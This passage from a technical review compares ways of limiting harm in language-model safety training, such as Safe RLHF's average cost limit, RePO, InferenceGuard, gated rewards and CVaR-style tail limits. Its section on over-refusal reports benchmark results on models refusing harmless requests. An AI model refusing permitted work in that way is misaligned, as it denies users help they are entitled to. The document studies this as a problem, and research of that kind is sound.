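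For public health, minor harm includes cooking with stale ingredients or spreading a cold. Moderate harm includes selling expired drugs on a large scale. Severe harm ranges from causing serious illness among the residents of a large city to releasing a virus that causes a global pandemic. The levels are in a sensible order, but the severe level covers harms that may differ in size by a factor of a thousand or more.

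The levels also have no numerical values, and which model counts as safer can depend on the values chosen. Suppose that, in every 1,000 responses, one model gives 30 answers with minor harm, while another gives three with minor harm and one with severe harm. If minor, moderate and severe count as 1, 2 and 3, the first model scores 30 and the second 6. If they count as 1, 100 and 10,000, the first still scores 30 but the second scores 10,003. Choosing the values means judging how many small harms are as bad as one large one, and annotators cannot settle that by reading responses more carefully. The developer, or somebody with authority over the developer, would have to make this judgement openly.

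The annotator also sees only text, while the definitions describe events in the world, such as an epidemic or an attack on a bank. The expected harm of an answer depends on whether it is accurate, whether the user could have found the same information elsewhere, and whether the user will act on it. An annotator without specialist knowledge cannot estimate these factors for a weapons recipe, and a specialist could estimate them only roughly.

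Ji and colleagues did not use the severity levels in the cost. They trained their cost model on harmlessness rankings and on labels with only two values, "harmful" and "harmless". They used the levels to train a separate moderation model, which screens prompts and responses. Its results give an idea of how well a network can learn severity:

| Level | Share of the model's verdicts that were correct | Share of actual cases it found |
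|---|---|---|
| Minor | 52% | 47% |
| Moderate | 77% | 85% |
| Severe | 71% | 64% |

The same model separated safe from unsafe with 93% accuracy, so grading harm was considerably harder than detecting it. It misclassified 36% of the severe cases, and these errors distort a severity-weighted average most because severe cases carry the most weight.

False alarms would also be a serious problem. The model wrongly assigned the severe level to 2.65% of the other cases. If one response in 100,000 were truly severe, false alarms at that rate would outnumber real cases by about 2,650 to one. The rate would probably be lower in ordinary use, because the dataset contains many moderately harmful answers that are easy to confuse with severe ones. But even a rate a thousand times lower would produce two or three false alarms for every real case. If every response labeled severe had a weight of 10,000,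 the average would mostly measure the classifier's mistakes.

### An average that depends on rare events

Even with perfect severity scores, the average cost would be hard to measure. In the earlier example, the two harms together have an expected size of 0.11. Suppose a developer who does not know this figure samples 100,000 responses and scores each one perfectly. The sample has about a 99% chance of missing the rare harm. If it does, the measured average is close to 0.01, about one-eleventh of the true value, and the model appears to be well within a limit of 0.05. In the other 1% of cases, the rare harm usually appears once and raises the measured average to about 10, roughly 90 times the true value. Almost any single sample therefore gives a badly wrong estimate, even though the estimates would average out to the right value over many such samples.

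Training would have the same problem, because λ follows the measured average. When the sample lacks the rare harm, λ changes only in response to the common one. One instance of the rare harm in a batch of 1,000 responses would raise that batch's average by 1,000. Under Safe RLHF's update rule, with λ at 1 and α at 0.04, an overshoot of that size would multiply λ by more than 10¹⁷. The moving average would soften the jump, and a ceiling on λ could contain it, but a single response would still be driving the change. Log-odds costs avoid such jumps because they give the catastrophic answer about the same score as an obvious insult.

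## Average limits and limits on every response

Under an average limit, very safe responses can make up for unsafe ones. Peng and colleagues called this "safety compensation" and illustrated it with two prompts. A model's response to one has a cost of −10, and its response to the other has a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of 0 even though half of its responses are unsafe.

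### How much harm an average allows

The amount of harm that fits under a limit depends on how safe the safe responses are. Suppose that every safe response costs −12, every unsafe response costs +10, and the threshold is −3, as in the later rounds of Safe RLHF. If a share p of the responses is unsafe, the average cost is

10p − 12(1 − p) = 22p − 12

The average cost stays within the limit as long as p is at most 9/22, so up to about 41% of responses may be unsafe. A cost of −12 is not unusual. Peng and colleagues found that the first-round Safe RLHF model had an average cost of −12.50 over all its responses.

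A stricter threshold helps only if the costs of safe responses stay the same. To limit unsafe responses to 1%, the developer in this example would need a threshold of −11.78, almost the cost of a safe response. If training made refusals more emphatic and their cost fell from −12 to −20, the same threshold would allow 27% of responses to be unsafe.

The limit also leaves open which prompts receive the unsafe responses, and the reward decides that. Suppose half of the prompts ask for insults to send to a colleague and half ask how to break into a house. A detailed burglary guide is far more useful to the person asking than a refusal is, so answering gains more reward there:

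| | Insults | Burglary |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a safe response | −12 | −12 |
| Cost of an unsafe response | +10 | +10 |
| Reward gained by answering unsafely | 2 | 6 |
| Reward gained per unit of extra cost | 0.09 | 0.27 |

With a threshold of −3, the policy with the highest reward gives no insults and answers 82% of the burglary prompts. With a multiplier of λ = 0.27, the burglary guide scores the same as a safe response, while the insult scores lower. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model would reduce this difference, but unsafe answers would still increase more for burglary than for insults relative to that model.

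The severity of the harm affects this result only through the cost. If annotators often missed the danger in a technical burglary guide, its cost might be only +2. The model could then answer every burglary prompt and 18% of the requests for insults without exceeding the average limit.

### A model that already met the limit

Peng and colleagues also produced safety compensation in a real model. They chose training prompts on which Alpaca-7B's average cost was already below the limit of 0, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Training with the average limit did not make the model safer, while their own method, which penalises each unsafe response, steadily reduced the number of unsafe responses.

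They ran the comparison with five random seeds, on sets of prompts where the starting average was above, near or below the limit. Near the end of training, about a third of the 128 responses in each batch were still unsafe under Safe RLHF, compared with only a few under their method.

The experiment shows that a model trained under an average limit can stop improving while it still often gives harmful answers. The researchers picked the prompts to create this situation, so the experiment does not show how often it would arise with ordinary data.

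### Rectified policy optimization

Peng and colleagues call their method rectified policy optimization, or RePO. It returns to the requirement that Dai and colleagues had replaced, that every response cost at most 0. The central change is to the cost, which becomes

C⁺ = max(C, 0)

Under this rectified cost, a safe response counts as 0 however safe it is, while an unsafe response keeps its original cost. The two responses with costs of −10 and 5 now count as 0 and 5, so their average is 2.5 instead of −2.5.

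Because the rectified cost is never negative, its average can be 0 only if the model never gives an unsafe response. A limit of 0 on this average is therefore the same as a limit on every response. Peng and colleagues use this to prove that the strict problem is equivalent to finding the policy with the best worst case, over all λ ≥ 0, of

average R − λ × average C⁺

The objective includes the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. If a policy ever gives an unsafe response, raising λ drives the objective towards minus infinity. Otherwise, the second term is 0 and λ has no effect.

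PPO trains on advantages rather than raw scores, and advantages measure how much better or worse the model did than it usually does from the same point. A response can be less harmful than usual and still be unsafe, so setting negative cost advantages to zero would not have the same effect as setting negative costs to zero. RePO instead splits each batch by the sign of the cost. It trains on the reward alone for responses with a cost of 0 or less, and on the same combination as Safe RLHF, (R − λC) / (1 + λ), for the rest.

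Safe RLHF applies the cost to every response, so a model gains by making a harmless answer still more cautious. RePO removes that incentive.

The weight λ follows a new rule as well:

new λ = old λ + α × (average C⁺), up to a maximum

Since C⁺ is never negative, λ can never fall. For Alpaca-7B, α was 0.1 and λ could range from 1 to 15. If 41% of a batch had a cost of 10 and the rest were safe, λ would rise by 0.41, and about 35 such batches would take it from 1 to 15. If only one response in a batch of 128 had a cost of 10, λ would rise by 0.008, but it would keep rising for as long as such responses appeared.

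Peng and colleagues added the maximum because λ could otherwise grow too fast to control, but the maximum also weakens the requirement. At λ = 15, a response with a cost of 0.2 loses 3 points, so it is still worth giving if its reward is more than 3 points higher than the safe alternative's. The requirement is weakest for responses just over the limit, where the cost model is also least certain.

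### Why the usual theory may fail

Paternain and colleagues proved that the duality gap is zero under Slater's condition, which requires some policy to keep the average cost strictly below the limit. No policy can do this when the limit on the average rectified cost is 0, because that average can't be negative. Peng and colleagues therefore expect the duality that Safe RLHF relies on to fail for strict limits. They describe their λ as a penalty that never decreases, not as a Lagrange multiplier.

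Without Slater's condition, the theorem does not guarantee a zero duality gap, though the gap may still be zero. In practice, the algorithm has no correct value of λ to find, because every finite λ leaves some chance of an unsafe response. The formula for the best policy at a fixed λ never reduces a response's probability to zero, even when the cost is rectified.

A developer could restore Slater's condition by allowing a little harm, such as an average rectified cost of 0.05, if some policy can get below that figure. This would be an ordinary limit on the average of a cost that is never negative, as in the robot case. RePO's penalty also depends on an average over each batch.

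Even so, the average rectified cost limits how many responses can have high costs. By Markov's inequality, a basic result about non-negative quantities, the share of responses with a cost of k or more is at most the average rectified cost divided by k. If that average is 0.05, no more than 0.5% of responses can have a cost of 10 or more. The original average gives no such bound, because negative costs can cancel any number of positive ones.

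A rectified average still counts one response with a cost of 10 the same as ten responses with a cost of 1. To treat the worst responses differently, a developer needs another kind of limit, such as a chance constraint or a limit on CVaR.

### How RePO compared with average limits

Peng and colleagues compared RePO with Safe RLHF and with the stepwise method of Wachi and colleagues, which also uses an average limit. Safe RLHF's first-round cost model scored responses to the PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts, where a cost of 0 or less counted as safe. GPT-4o also graded responses to about 500 prompts, most of them from four other public datasets, and scores above 5 counted as safe.

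| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Safe, by the cost model | Safe, by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B | Stepwise | −8.32 | 80.72% | 59.50% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Instruction examples only | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
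| Llama3.2-3B | Stepwise | 4.12 | 53.73% | 24.95% |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

RePO left fewer than half as many unsafe responses as Safe RLHF on both starting models, as measured by the cost model. A model can stay well within an average limit and still give unsafe responses. Safe RLHF's version of Alpaca-7B had an average cost 12.5 points below the limit of 0, yet nearly one in ten of its responses was unsafe.

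RePO also raised the average reward, by 1.01 for Alpaca-7B and by 0.16 for the Llama model, while Safe RLHF lowered it by 0.71 and 1.20, respectively. The stepwise method raised the Llama model's reward by 2.90 but left the model over the limit.

Peng and colleagues treat the comparison with Safe RLHF as a test of the rectified cost alone, but the models differed in other ways too. For Alpaca, they used a Safe RLHF model that Dai and colleagues had already released. They trained both Llama versions themselves, but with a learning rate two and a half times as high for RePO. The cost model used to score the responses had also supplied the training signal for RePO and Safe RLHF, so its scores may overstate the safety of both. GPT-4o, a more independent check, also rated RePO the safest, but it rated 28% of the responses from RePO's best model unsafe. RePO therefore reduced harm more than the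 average limits did here, but it still left many responses unsafe.

### Why training cannot make every response safe

More training would not have closed this gap completely, because a language model gives every possible text some probability. It computes token probabilities with the softmax function, which uses exponentials, and an exponential is never zero. If any possible text has a cost above 0, no such model strictly satisfies a limit on every response.

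Later research has often kept the average limit for this reason. In *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, Du, Kong and Srikant (2025) began with a limit on every response, described the resulting problem as hard to solve with neural networks, and replaced the limit with one on expected cost. They listed four earlier methods, including Safe RLHF, that had made the same change.

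A strict guarantee needs some control over how the model generates text. One option is truncated sampling, which keeps only the most probable tokens at each step and gives the rest a probability of zero. This rules out many texts, but keeping even two tokens per step leaves more than 10³⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens, and all of them would have to be safe. The other option is a safety filter that checks the text and blocks it if necessary, but the guarantee is then only as reliable as the filter's judgement.

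### A guarantee for each response

Researchers at Huawei and two London universities tried to enforce a limit on each response during generation. Their paper, *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025), presents InferenceGuard, a method that does not change the language model's weights. In mathematics, "almost surely" means "with probability one".

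InferenceGuard gives each response its own safety budget, which was 10 in the experiments. As the model writes, InferenceGuard subtracts the cost of each new piece of text from the budget. The remaining budget is part of the state, along with the prompt and the text so far, so the choice of the next token can depend on how much is left. If the budget runs out, the response receives an infinite penalty.

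The guarantee holds because a policy with any chance of running out of budget would have an infinite expected penalty. A policy with a finite expected penalty therefore keeps within the budget with probability one.

The theorem assumes that such a policy exists, which is a hard condition to meet. A model that samples from the full softmax does not meet it if even one possible text would exhaust the budget. The theorem also requires that costs are never negative, since a negative cost later in the text would restore budget already used. The experiments took their costs from Dai and colleagues' cost model, whose scores can be negative, so this assumption holds only if negative scores are set to zero.

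The working version replaces the infinite penalty with a large finite one, so enough reward can again outweigh the risk of running out. If the penalty is 1,000, a one-in-a-million chance of running out adds only 0.001 to the expected penalty.

InferenceGuard samples several continuations of the text, keeps the best ones, and extends them until the response is complete. A small network called a critic predicts whether each continuation will end within budget and how useful the finished response will be. If no continuation is safe, the program samples again, excluding the tokens that failed at each position. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their selection rule doesn't determine how many samples it will take to find a safe response.

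On the PKU-SafeRLHF test set, 91.04% of responses stayed within budget when the underlying model was Alpaca-7B, and 100% did when it was Beaver-7B-v3, which Safe RLHF had already made much safer. A response was within budget if its total cost was at most 10, as measured by the same cost model that guided the search. About 9% of Alpaca's responses went over budget, so the theorem does not describe the working program. The researchers also left jailbreaks to future work.

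Their comparisons are still useful evidence about the form of the limit. They added a Lagrange multiplier to several other search methods, so that each chose text by a weighted sum of usefulness and cost. Some of these methods reached a reasonable average cost, but none kept every response within budget, and they were overly cautious with answers that were already safe. Two of the methods came second to InferenceGuard when the researchers gave them a budget for each response instead, so the per-response budget seems to explain part of the gain.

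### Gated rewards

AI companies have used a simpler way to stop helpfulness from making up for harm. They let a response's safety score control how much its helpfulness counts.

Meta did this for its 2023 chat models. *Llama 2* (2023) describes two reward models, one for safety and one for helpfulness, and a rule for choosing between them. A response received its safety score if Meta had tagged the prompt as likely to draw out unsafe answers, or if the safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise it received its helpfulness score. When the rule caught a dangerous answer, being detailed or well written did not raise that answer's score.

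On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses below the 0.15 cut-off were unsafe, but the cut-off caught only 55% of all unsafe responses. An unsafe response that it missed would be rewarded for helpfulness alone if the prompt was untagged, so the gate depended heavily on the tags.

OpenAI adopted a smoother gate for GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, score each response for helpfulness (h) and safety (s), both from 0 to 1, and use the product as the reward:

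r = h × s

A response that severely or definitely violates OpenAI's policy gets a safety score of 0 and no reward, however helpful it is. Under Safe RLHF's objective, R − λC, a sufficiently high reward can outweigh any finite cost. OpenAI's helpfulness score also gives credit for explaining a refusal and suggesting safe alternatives, so the model can earn a good reward without doing what the user asked.

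When the safety score is between 0 and 1, the product still allows some safety to be traded for helpfulness. Suppose a safe answer has h = 0.5 and s = 1, while a fuller answer that slightly violates the policy has h = 0.9 and s = 0.6. The fuller answer earns 0.54 and the safe one 0.50. Yuan and colleagues reserve intermediate safety scores for borderline violations of low severity, so the trade should allow only minor harm. A definite but moderate violation earns 0, the same as help with a mass-casualty weapon.

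Yuan and colleagues compared this method with training that rewards a model for correctly refusing or complying, in a controlled experiment where the two models were otherwise the same. In human ratings of answers about illegal activity, 90% of responses from the model trained with this method were safe, compared with 87% from the refusal-trained model. Reviewers found its response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%. Its share of clearly unsafe responses was also a third lower.

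The failures also became less severe. An AI grader rated the possible harm of the unsafe responses to 620 prompts related to biological risk. It rated the harm as moderate or high for 42.7% of the unsafe responses from o3, an earlier OpenAI model that had learned to refuse, and 14.7% of those from GPT-5. These two models differ in many other ways, but the controlled pair showed the same shift towards milder failures.

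The results support rewarding safe help over refusal. They do not show that a gate works better than an average limit, because OpenAI did not train a model with an average limit for comparison.

A gated reward gives harmful answers no credit, but it too sets no limit on how often they occur, because training still maximises the average reward. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 10,000, and replacing it with a safe answer would raise the reward for that prompt by 0.5. Removing all such answers would raise the average reward by 0.00005. If the extra caution lowered the average reward on other prompts by 0.0001, training would favour keeping the harmful answers.

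### The cost of refusing too much

A model can meet any limit on harm by refusing every question. Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests, often because they resemble harmful ones. A limit on every response might be expected to cause more over-refusal than a limit on the average, since fewer policies satisfy it.

How much worse depends on the cost model's mistakes. If it wrongly gives a harmless answer a cost of 2, an average limit still lets the language model give that answer, though it uses up some of the allowance, while a strict limit forbids it. At the error rate that Pandit and colleagues measured for Safe RLHF's cost model, a strict limit would forbid about nine in ten harmless answers. Even with a much better cost model, it would forbid some.

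An average limit causes over-refusal in a different way. It rewards a model for making safe answers even safer, which usually means making them more guarded. RePO removes that reward, which may be why it increased helpfulness where Safe RLHF reduced it. The measurement is weak evidence, however, because a reward model scored helpfulness on prompts chosen to test safety. Harmless prompts that sound dangerous would have been a better test.

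Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, report that safety training still often increases refusals of harmless requests, and that teaching models to reason first only partly helps. In their method, the model earns reward only for helpfulness on harmless prompts. On harmful prompts, it earns reward for a safe final answer and, separately, for exploring harmful interpretations in its reasoning before it answers. The safety score depends on the worst category of harm in the answer, so a low harm score for violence cannot offset a high one for hate speech.

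The researchers included harmless prompts partly to stop the model from learning to refuse everything. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model had the best balance of safety and over-refusal among the open models of its class and size that they tested. But the method requires someone to sort the training prompts into harmful and harmless, which is hardest for the ambiguous requests that cause most over-refusal.

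Recent tests of finished models show that the problem remains. In *SSP-Bench*, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) generated new prompts to test 24 models and found a strong positive link between how often a model refused harmful requests and how often it refused harmless ones.

Models that refuse more often are not always better at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models 141 questions about protein design, in sets of three that described the same task with a harmless, borderline or potentially dangerous protein. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. The paper also reports Youden's J, the rate of correct detections minus the rate of false alarms, so a model that refuses everything scores 0. Grok 4.20 had the highest score, 0.787, although six models refused more often. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier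 versions and was no better at detecting the dangerous cases.

Half of the 18 frontier models in that study sometimes gave partial help with the potentially dangerous proteins and added warnings. Counting refusals misses these answers, and classifying them as either safe or unsafe works badly because the danger depends on which details the model leaves out.

Not all refusals come from the model's training, either. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) separates refusals that a model writes from requests that the provider's classifier blocks. On OR-Bench-Hard, a public set of harmless prompts that look harmful, the classifier blocked 17.4% of requests to Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. Changing the limit used in training would not affect the classifier's blocks, which make up about three-quarters of those refusals.

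## Limits on the worst share of responses

A developer can limit the cost of the worst responses, such as the worst 1%, instead of the average cost or the cost of every response. Banks and insurers measure their exposure to large losses by looking at their worst outcomes, and several research groups have adapted the same measures to language models.

Two hypothetical models, each with 1,000 responses, show how the measures differ. Ten of model A's responses have a cost of 10, one of model B's has a cost of 100, and all the others have a cost of 0. Cost here measures severity, so B's one harmful response is ten times as harmful as each of A's ten. Both models have an average cost of 0.1, so any limit on average cost is either met by both or exceeded by both.

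### Measures of the tail

A chance constraint limits how often the cost passes a set level. If C is the cost of a randomly drawn response, k the cost level and s the permitted share, it reads

P(C > k) ≤ s

Suppose that at most 0.5% of responses may have a cost above 5. Model A fails because 1% of its responses exceed that limit, and model B passes because only 0.1% do. The constraint limits how many responses exceed 5 but not by how much, so B would still pass if its one bad response had a cost of a million instead of 100.

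Value at risk (VaR) starts from the share and gives the cost. Let Q(q) be the lowest cost that at least a share q of responses stay at or below. This is the quantile function, and VaR at level a is simply

VaR = Q(a)

At the 99.5% level, A's VaR is 10 and B's is 0. Limiting VaR to 5 is equivalent to the chance constraint in the last paragraph, so B again passes and A fails.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) averages all the costs from that level upwards:

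CVaR = 1 / (1 − a) × ∫ Q(q) dq, from q = a to q = 1

At 99%, CVaR is the average cost of the ten worst responses in 1,000. A's ten worst responses each have a cost of 10, while B has one at 100 and nine at 0, so CVaR is 10 for both models. At 99.9%, only the single worst response counts, so CVaR is 10 for A and 100 for B. B's VaR at 99.9% is still 0, because 999 of its 1,000 responses have a cost of 0. CVaR is never lower than VaR at the same level, so a limit of 5 on CVaR at 99% guarantees that no more than 1% of responses have a cost above 5. It also restricts how bad those responses can be.

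Entropic risk has no cut-off. It applies an exponential to every cost, so that large costs dominate:

entropic risk = (1 / γ) × log E[e^(γC)]

When γ is close to 0, this measure is almost the average cost, and as γ grows it approaches the cost of the worst possible response. At γ = 0.01, A scores 0.11 and B scores 0.17. At γ = 0.1, A scores 0.17 and B scores 31.4. A developer would find it hard to choose γ, because the right value depends on the units of the cost.

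A spectral risk measure is a weighted average of the quantiles:

spectral risk = ∫ φ(q) Q(q) dq, from q = 0 to q = 1

The weights φ(q) are never negative, add up to 1 and never fall as q rises, so a worse response always counts at least as much as a milder one. Equal weights give the ordinary average. Weights of 0 below level a and 1 / (1 − a) above it give CVaR. VaR does not qualify, because it puts all the weight on one quantile and none on the worse ones beyond it. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) lists several gentler choices, including linear weights, φ(q) = 2q. Linear weights barely separate the two models, which score 0.199 and 0.200, because even the worst response counts only twice as much as in the ordinary average.

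First-order stochastic dominance compares two whole models and involves no weights at all. The new model must cost no more than the old one at any quantile:

Q_new(q) ≤ Q_old(q) for every q

A model that meets this condition is at least as good as the other on the average, on CVaR at every level and on every other spectral measure. However, many pairs of models cannot be ranked this way. For example, model A has a cost of 10 and model B a cost of 0 between the 99% and 99.9% quantiles, but beyond the 99.9% quantile A has a cost of 10 and B a cost of 100, so neither dominates.

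| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Share of responses costing more than 5 | 1% | 0.1% |
| VaR at 99.5% | 10 | 0 |
| VaR at 99.9% | 10 | 0 |
| CVaR at 99% | 10 | 10 |
| CVaR at 99.9% | 10 | 100 |
| Entropic risk, γ = 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Entropic risk, γ = 0.1 | 0.17 | 31.4 |
| Spectral risk, linear weights | 0.199 | 0.200 |

Which model is safer depends on the row. Someone who fears frequent moderate harm would choose a chance constraint and prefer B, while someone who fears disasters would choose CVaR at a very high level and prefer A.

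### What a tail limit still allows

Because Safe RLHF's costs can be negative, a limit on the tail still allows safety compensation, in which safe responses offset unsafe ones, as a limit on the whole average does. With the earlier figures of −12 for a safe response, +10 for an unsafe one and a threshold of −3, a model can meet the average limit with 41% of its responses unsafe. If the threshold applies to CVaR at 99% instead, up to 41% of the worst 1% of responses may be unsafe. That is 0.41% of all responses, so the tail limit is a hundred times stricter.

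RePO rectifies the cost first, setting negative values to zero, so very safe responses can't offset harmful ones. Limiting the average rectified cost also limits the tail, because CVaR at level a can't exceed that average divided by 1 − a. An average of 0.05 guarantees a CVaR of at most 5 at the 99% level, but only at most 50 at the 99.9% level.

A tail limit also depends on what the cost measures. With log-odds costs, crude insults could fill the worst 1% of responses, while a technical weapons recipe that half the annotators misread stayed outside it. Replacing the average with CVaR would then make training focus more on the insults.

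### Training on the worst cases

The most direct way to lower a CVaR is to train only on the worst responses in each batch. Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, did this with a single reward and no separate cost model. They objected to the safety compensation that Safe RLHF's constraint allows. Since a low reward is the bad outcome here, their CVaR averages the lowest rewards:

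CVaR = E[R | R ≤ the reward at quantile a]

In each round the model writes a batch of responses, a fixed reward model scores them, and the algorithm updates the model using only those with the lowest scores. If a is 0.2 and the batch has 100 responses, the algorithm keeps the 20 lowest-scoring. Training only on the worst responses from the start would give the model no examples of a hard prompt handled well. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore began with a model already trained on good examples, used whole batches for the first rounds, and then gradually discarded the better responses until only the chosen share remained.

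They tested the method on text completion. A model received the start of a film review and had to continue it in a positive tone, or the start of a comment (often an abusive one) and had to continue it without toxicity. The main experiments used GPT-2, a small model from 2019 with 117 million parameters. The scores below are averages over the worst-scoring prompts in a random sample of 5,000, and higher is better.

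| Training | Film reviews | Wikipedia comments | RealToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2.61 | 0.35 | 1.66 |
| Good examples only | −2.47 | 0.53 | 1.15 |
| Ordinary RLHF | −1.16 | 1.69 | 2.56 |
| Worst responses only | −0.44 | 2.06 | 2.83 |

Training on the worst responses gave the best result on all three tasks. The gain on film reviews is the least certain, since scores varied by 0.37 to 0.51 between training runs. With GPT-J (6 billion parameters), the score on the hardest reviews rose from −1.51 under ordinary RLHF to −1.11, in one run that covered 70% of the training data. Fluency fell slightly, with GPT-2's perplexity (which is lower when a model finds good text more predictable) rising from 44.3 to 47.4.

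The tail in these tests consists of the worst prompts, so the figures show how the models typically handle a hostile prompt, not how often they give a terrible answer to an ordinary one. The shares were also much larger than one in a thousand. Chaudhary and colleagues compared training on the worst 40%, 30% and 20% of responses. Average reward rose from 1.57 to 1.74 and then 1.76, while perplexity rose from 46.3 to 48.6. The method improves the tail as much as it can without setting a threshold, so nobody has to decide how much harm is acceptable.

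In *Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) start from Safe RLHF's constrained problem instead. They describe Safe RLHF as risk-neutral and say it cannot control unlikely harms with severe consequences. One of them, Yaodong Yang of Peking University, is also an author of Safe RLHF.

Their method uses a nested risk measure, which applies CVaR or entropic risk at each token rather than once to the finished response. Suppose that 10% of responses open with a risky first sentence, that 10% of those go on to a harmful answer with a cost of 100, and that all other responses cost 0. Then 1% of responses are harmful, and ordinary CVaR at 90% is 10. Nested CVaR is calculated backwards from the end of the response. After a risky opening, the worst 10% of continuations all cost 100, so the opening is scored 100. Risky openings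 are the worst 10% of openings, so the whole model also scores 100. In this example, applying CVaR twice at 90% gives the same result as applying it once at 99%.

Nesting is practical because the risk at each token can be calculated from the risk at the next one, the kind of recursion that standard reinforcement learning relies on. But taking the worst 10% of the worst 10%, and repeating this for each of a response's hundreds of tokens, gives a number that no longer corresponds to any share of responses a developer could name. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary risk measures are easier to interpret and that nested ones are more conservative.

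The working algorithm is also further from a tail limit than the theory is. It follows the stepwise method of Wachi and colleagues, training first for helpfulness and then for safety on preference pairs. In the safety-training formula, the risk measure applies to the ratio between the helpful model's token probabilities and the new model's, so it penalises unusually large departures from the helpful model. No step averages the costs of the most harmful responses. The algorithm also follows Wachi and colleagues in blending the weights of a helpful model and a very cautious one instead of searching for λ, so the developer sets a blending ratio, not a limit on tail risk.

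Zhang and colleagues trained on about 27,000 preference pairs and compared the results with the three released Safe RLHF models and the stepwise method, among others. DeepSeek-R1 judged helpfulness on 129 everyday prompts and safety on the 83 red-teaming prompts from the Safe RLHF study. They also used a benchmark of 569 multi-turn conversations. They report high helpfulness, strong safety and a significant reduction in tail risk. However, 83 red-teaming prompts are too few to support much about rare answers, though the safety claim may well be right for typical prompts of this kind.

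### Comparing every quantile

Chittepu and colleagues built their method, RAD (Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance), on stochastic dominance. They wanted the trained model to have lower costs than a reference model across the whole distribution. The reference is the model as it was before reinforcement learning. RAD measures the improvement as

gain = ∫ w(q) × max(Q_ref(q) − Q_new(q), 0) dq, from q = 0 to q = 1

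and requires the gain to reach a chosen bar, which was 10 in the experiments. The weights w(q) decide which quantiles matter. Equal weights spread the attention evenly, CVaR weights put all of it on the worst share, and the other spectral measures lie in between. In principle a developer could use steep weights for a medical assistant and flatter ones for a general chatbot.

During training, the algorithm samples responses, scores them with the cost model, sorts the costs and compares them with the reference model's sorted costs. A Lagrange multiplier rises while the improvement over the reference model is below the required level. Each response earns credit for every quantile of the model's own costs that its cost is at or below, provided the model has improved at that quantile. Comparing sorted costs is a special case of optimal transport, the mathematics of reshaping one pile of material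 into another with the least effort. Chittepu and colleagues used a smoothed version so that small changes in the costs would not cause jumps in training.

The max in the formula creates a problem. It counts the quantiles that improved and sets the ones that got worse to zero. Suppose the reference model's responses all cost 0, and the new model's cost −20 in 99% of cases and +100 in the other 1%. With CVaR weights at 95%, each quantile in the worst 5% has a weight of 20:

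gain = 20 × 0.04 × 20 = 16

CVaR at 95% = (0.04 × (−20) + 0.01 × 100) / 0.05 = 4

The gain of 16 exceeds the threshold of 10, so the multiplier would now fall, even though the model's CVaR has risen from 0 to 4. The responses with a cost of +100 did not lower the score. Apart from the smoothing, they receive no credit, the same as a response with a cost of +1.

Chittepu and colleagues' own theorem explains the discrepancy. Define the loss as the same integral over the quantiles that got worse, which they call reverse violations. Then

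fall in spectral risk = gain − loss

In the example, the loss is 20 × 0.01 × 100 = 20, so gain minus loss is 16 − 20 = −4. A gain of 10 therefore guarantees that CVaR falls by 10 only if reverse violations are zero, meaning that no quantile with any weight has become worse. Chittepu and colleagues state this condition and say that the violations typically approach zero as training settles, but the constraint does not require this. A developer could guarantee the fall by limiting CVaR itself, which means requiring gain minus loss to reach the threshold, or by also requiring the loss to be zero, which would be dominance proper.

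The example works only with an extreme cost. RAD's experiments used CVaR at 90%, and at that level the same invented model's CVaR falls to −8. It would rise only if the 1% of bad responses had a cost above 180. When Chittepu and colleagues compared the trained models with the reference, gain minus loss was positive for every choice of weights, so each version lowered the measure it was meant to lower. The gap matters most for harms that are rare and far worse than the rest, which are the harms that concern this comparison of limits.

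### Tail weights against an average limit

The RAD study is a fairly close comparison between an average limit and tail limits. Chittepu and colleagues trained all the models from Qwen2.5-3B, which has 3 billion parameters, using the same reward and cost models. The reference model's average cost was about 0, so they gave Safe RLHF a threshold of −10 to match the bar of 10. They repeated each run with three random seeds.

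The cost model rated the harmlessness of responses to test prompts from BeaverTails, the dataset that also supplied the training preferences. GPT-4o-mini compared pairs of responses to prompts from HarmBench, a red-teaming benchmark that was not used in training. The last three columns show how often each RAD model's response was less harmful than Safe RLHF's, equally harmful or more harmful.

| Weights | Safe, by the cost model | Less harmful | Tie | More harmful |
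|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaR at 90% | 88% | 39.6% | 28.6% | 31.8% |
| Uniform | 92% | 38.0% | 22.2% | 39.8% |
| Linear | 94% | 34.2% | 37.0% | 28.9% |
| Exponential | 96% | 28.0% | 52.2% | 19.9% |
| Power | 96% | 30.4% | 48.9% | 20.7% |
| Wang (from insurance pricing) | 96% | 24.7% | 49.7% | 25.5% |
| CVaR at 90% | 97% | 28.6% | 46.5% | 24.9% |

Safe RLHF gave safe responses 93% of the time, compared with 55% for the reference model. CVaR weights cut Safe RLHF's unsafe share from 7% to 3%, while VaR weights raised it to 12%. The VaR result also varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. VaR depends on a single quantile and does nothing to make the responses beyond it safer, which may explain both the higher unsafe share and the variation.

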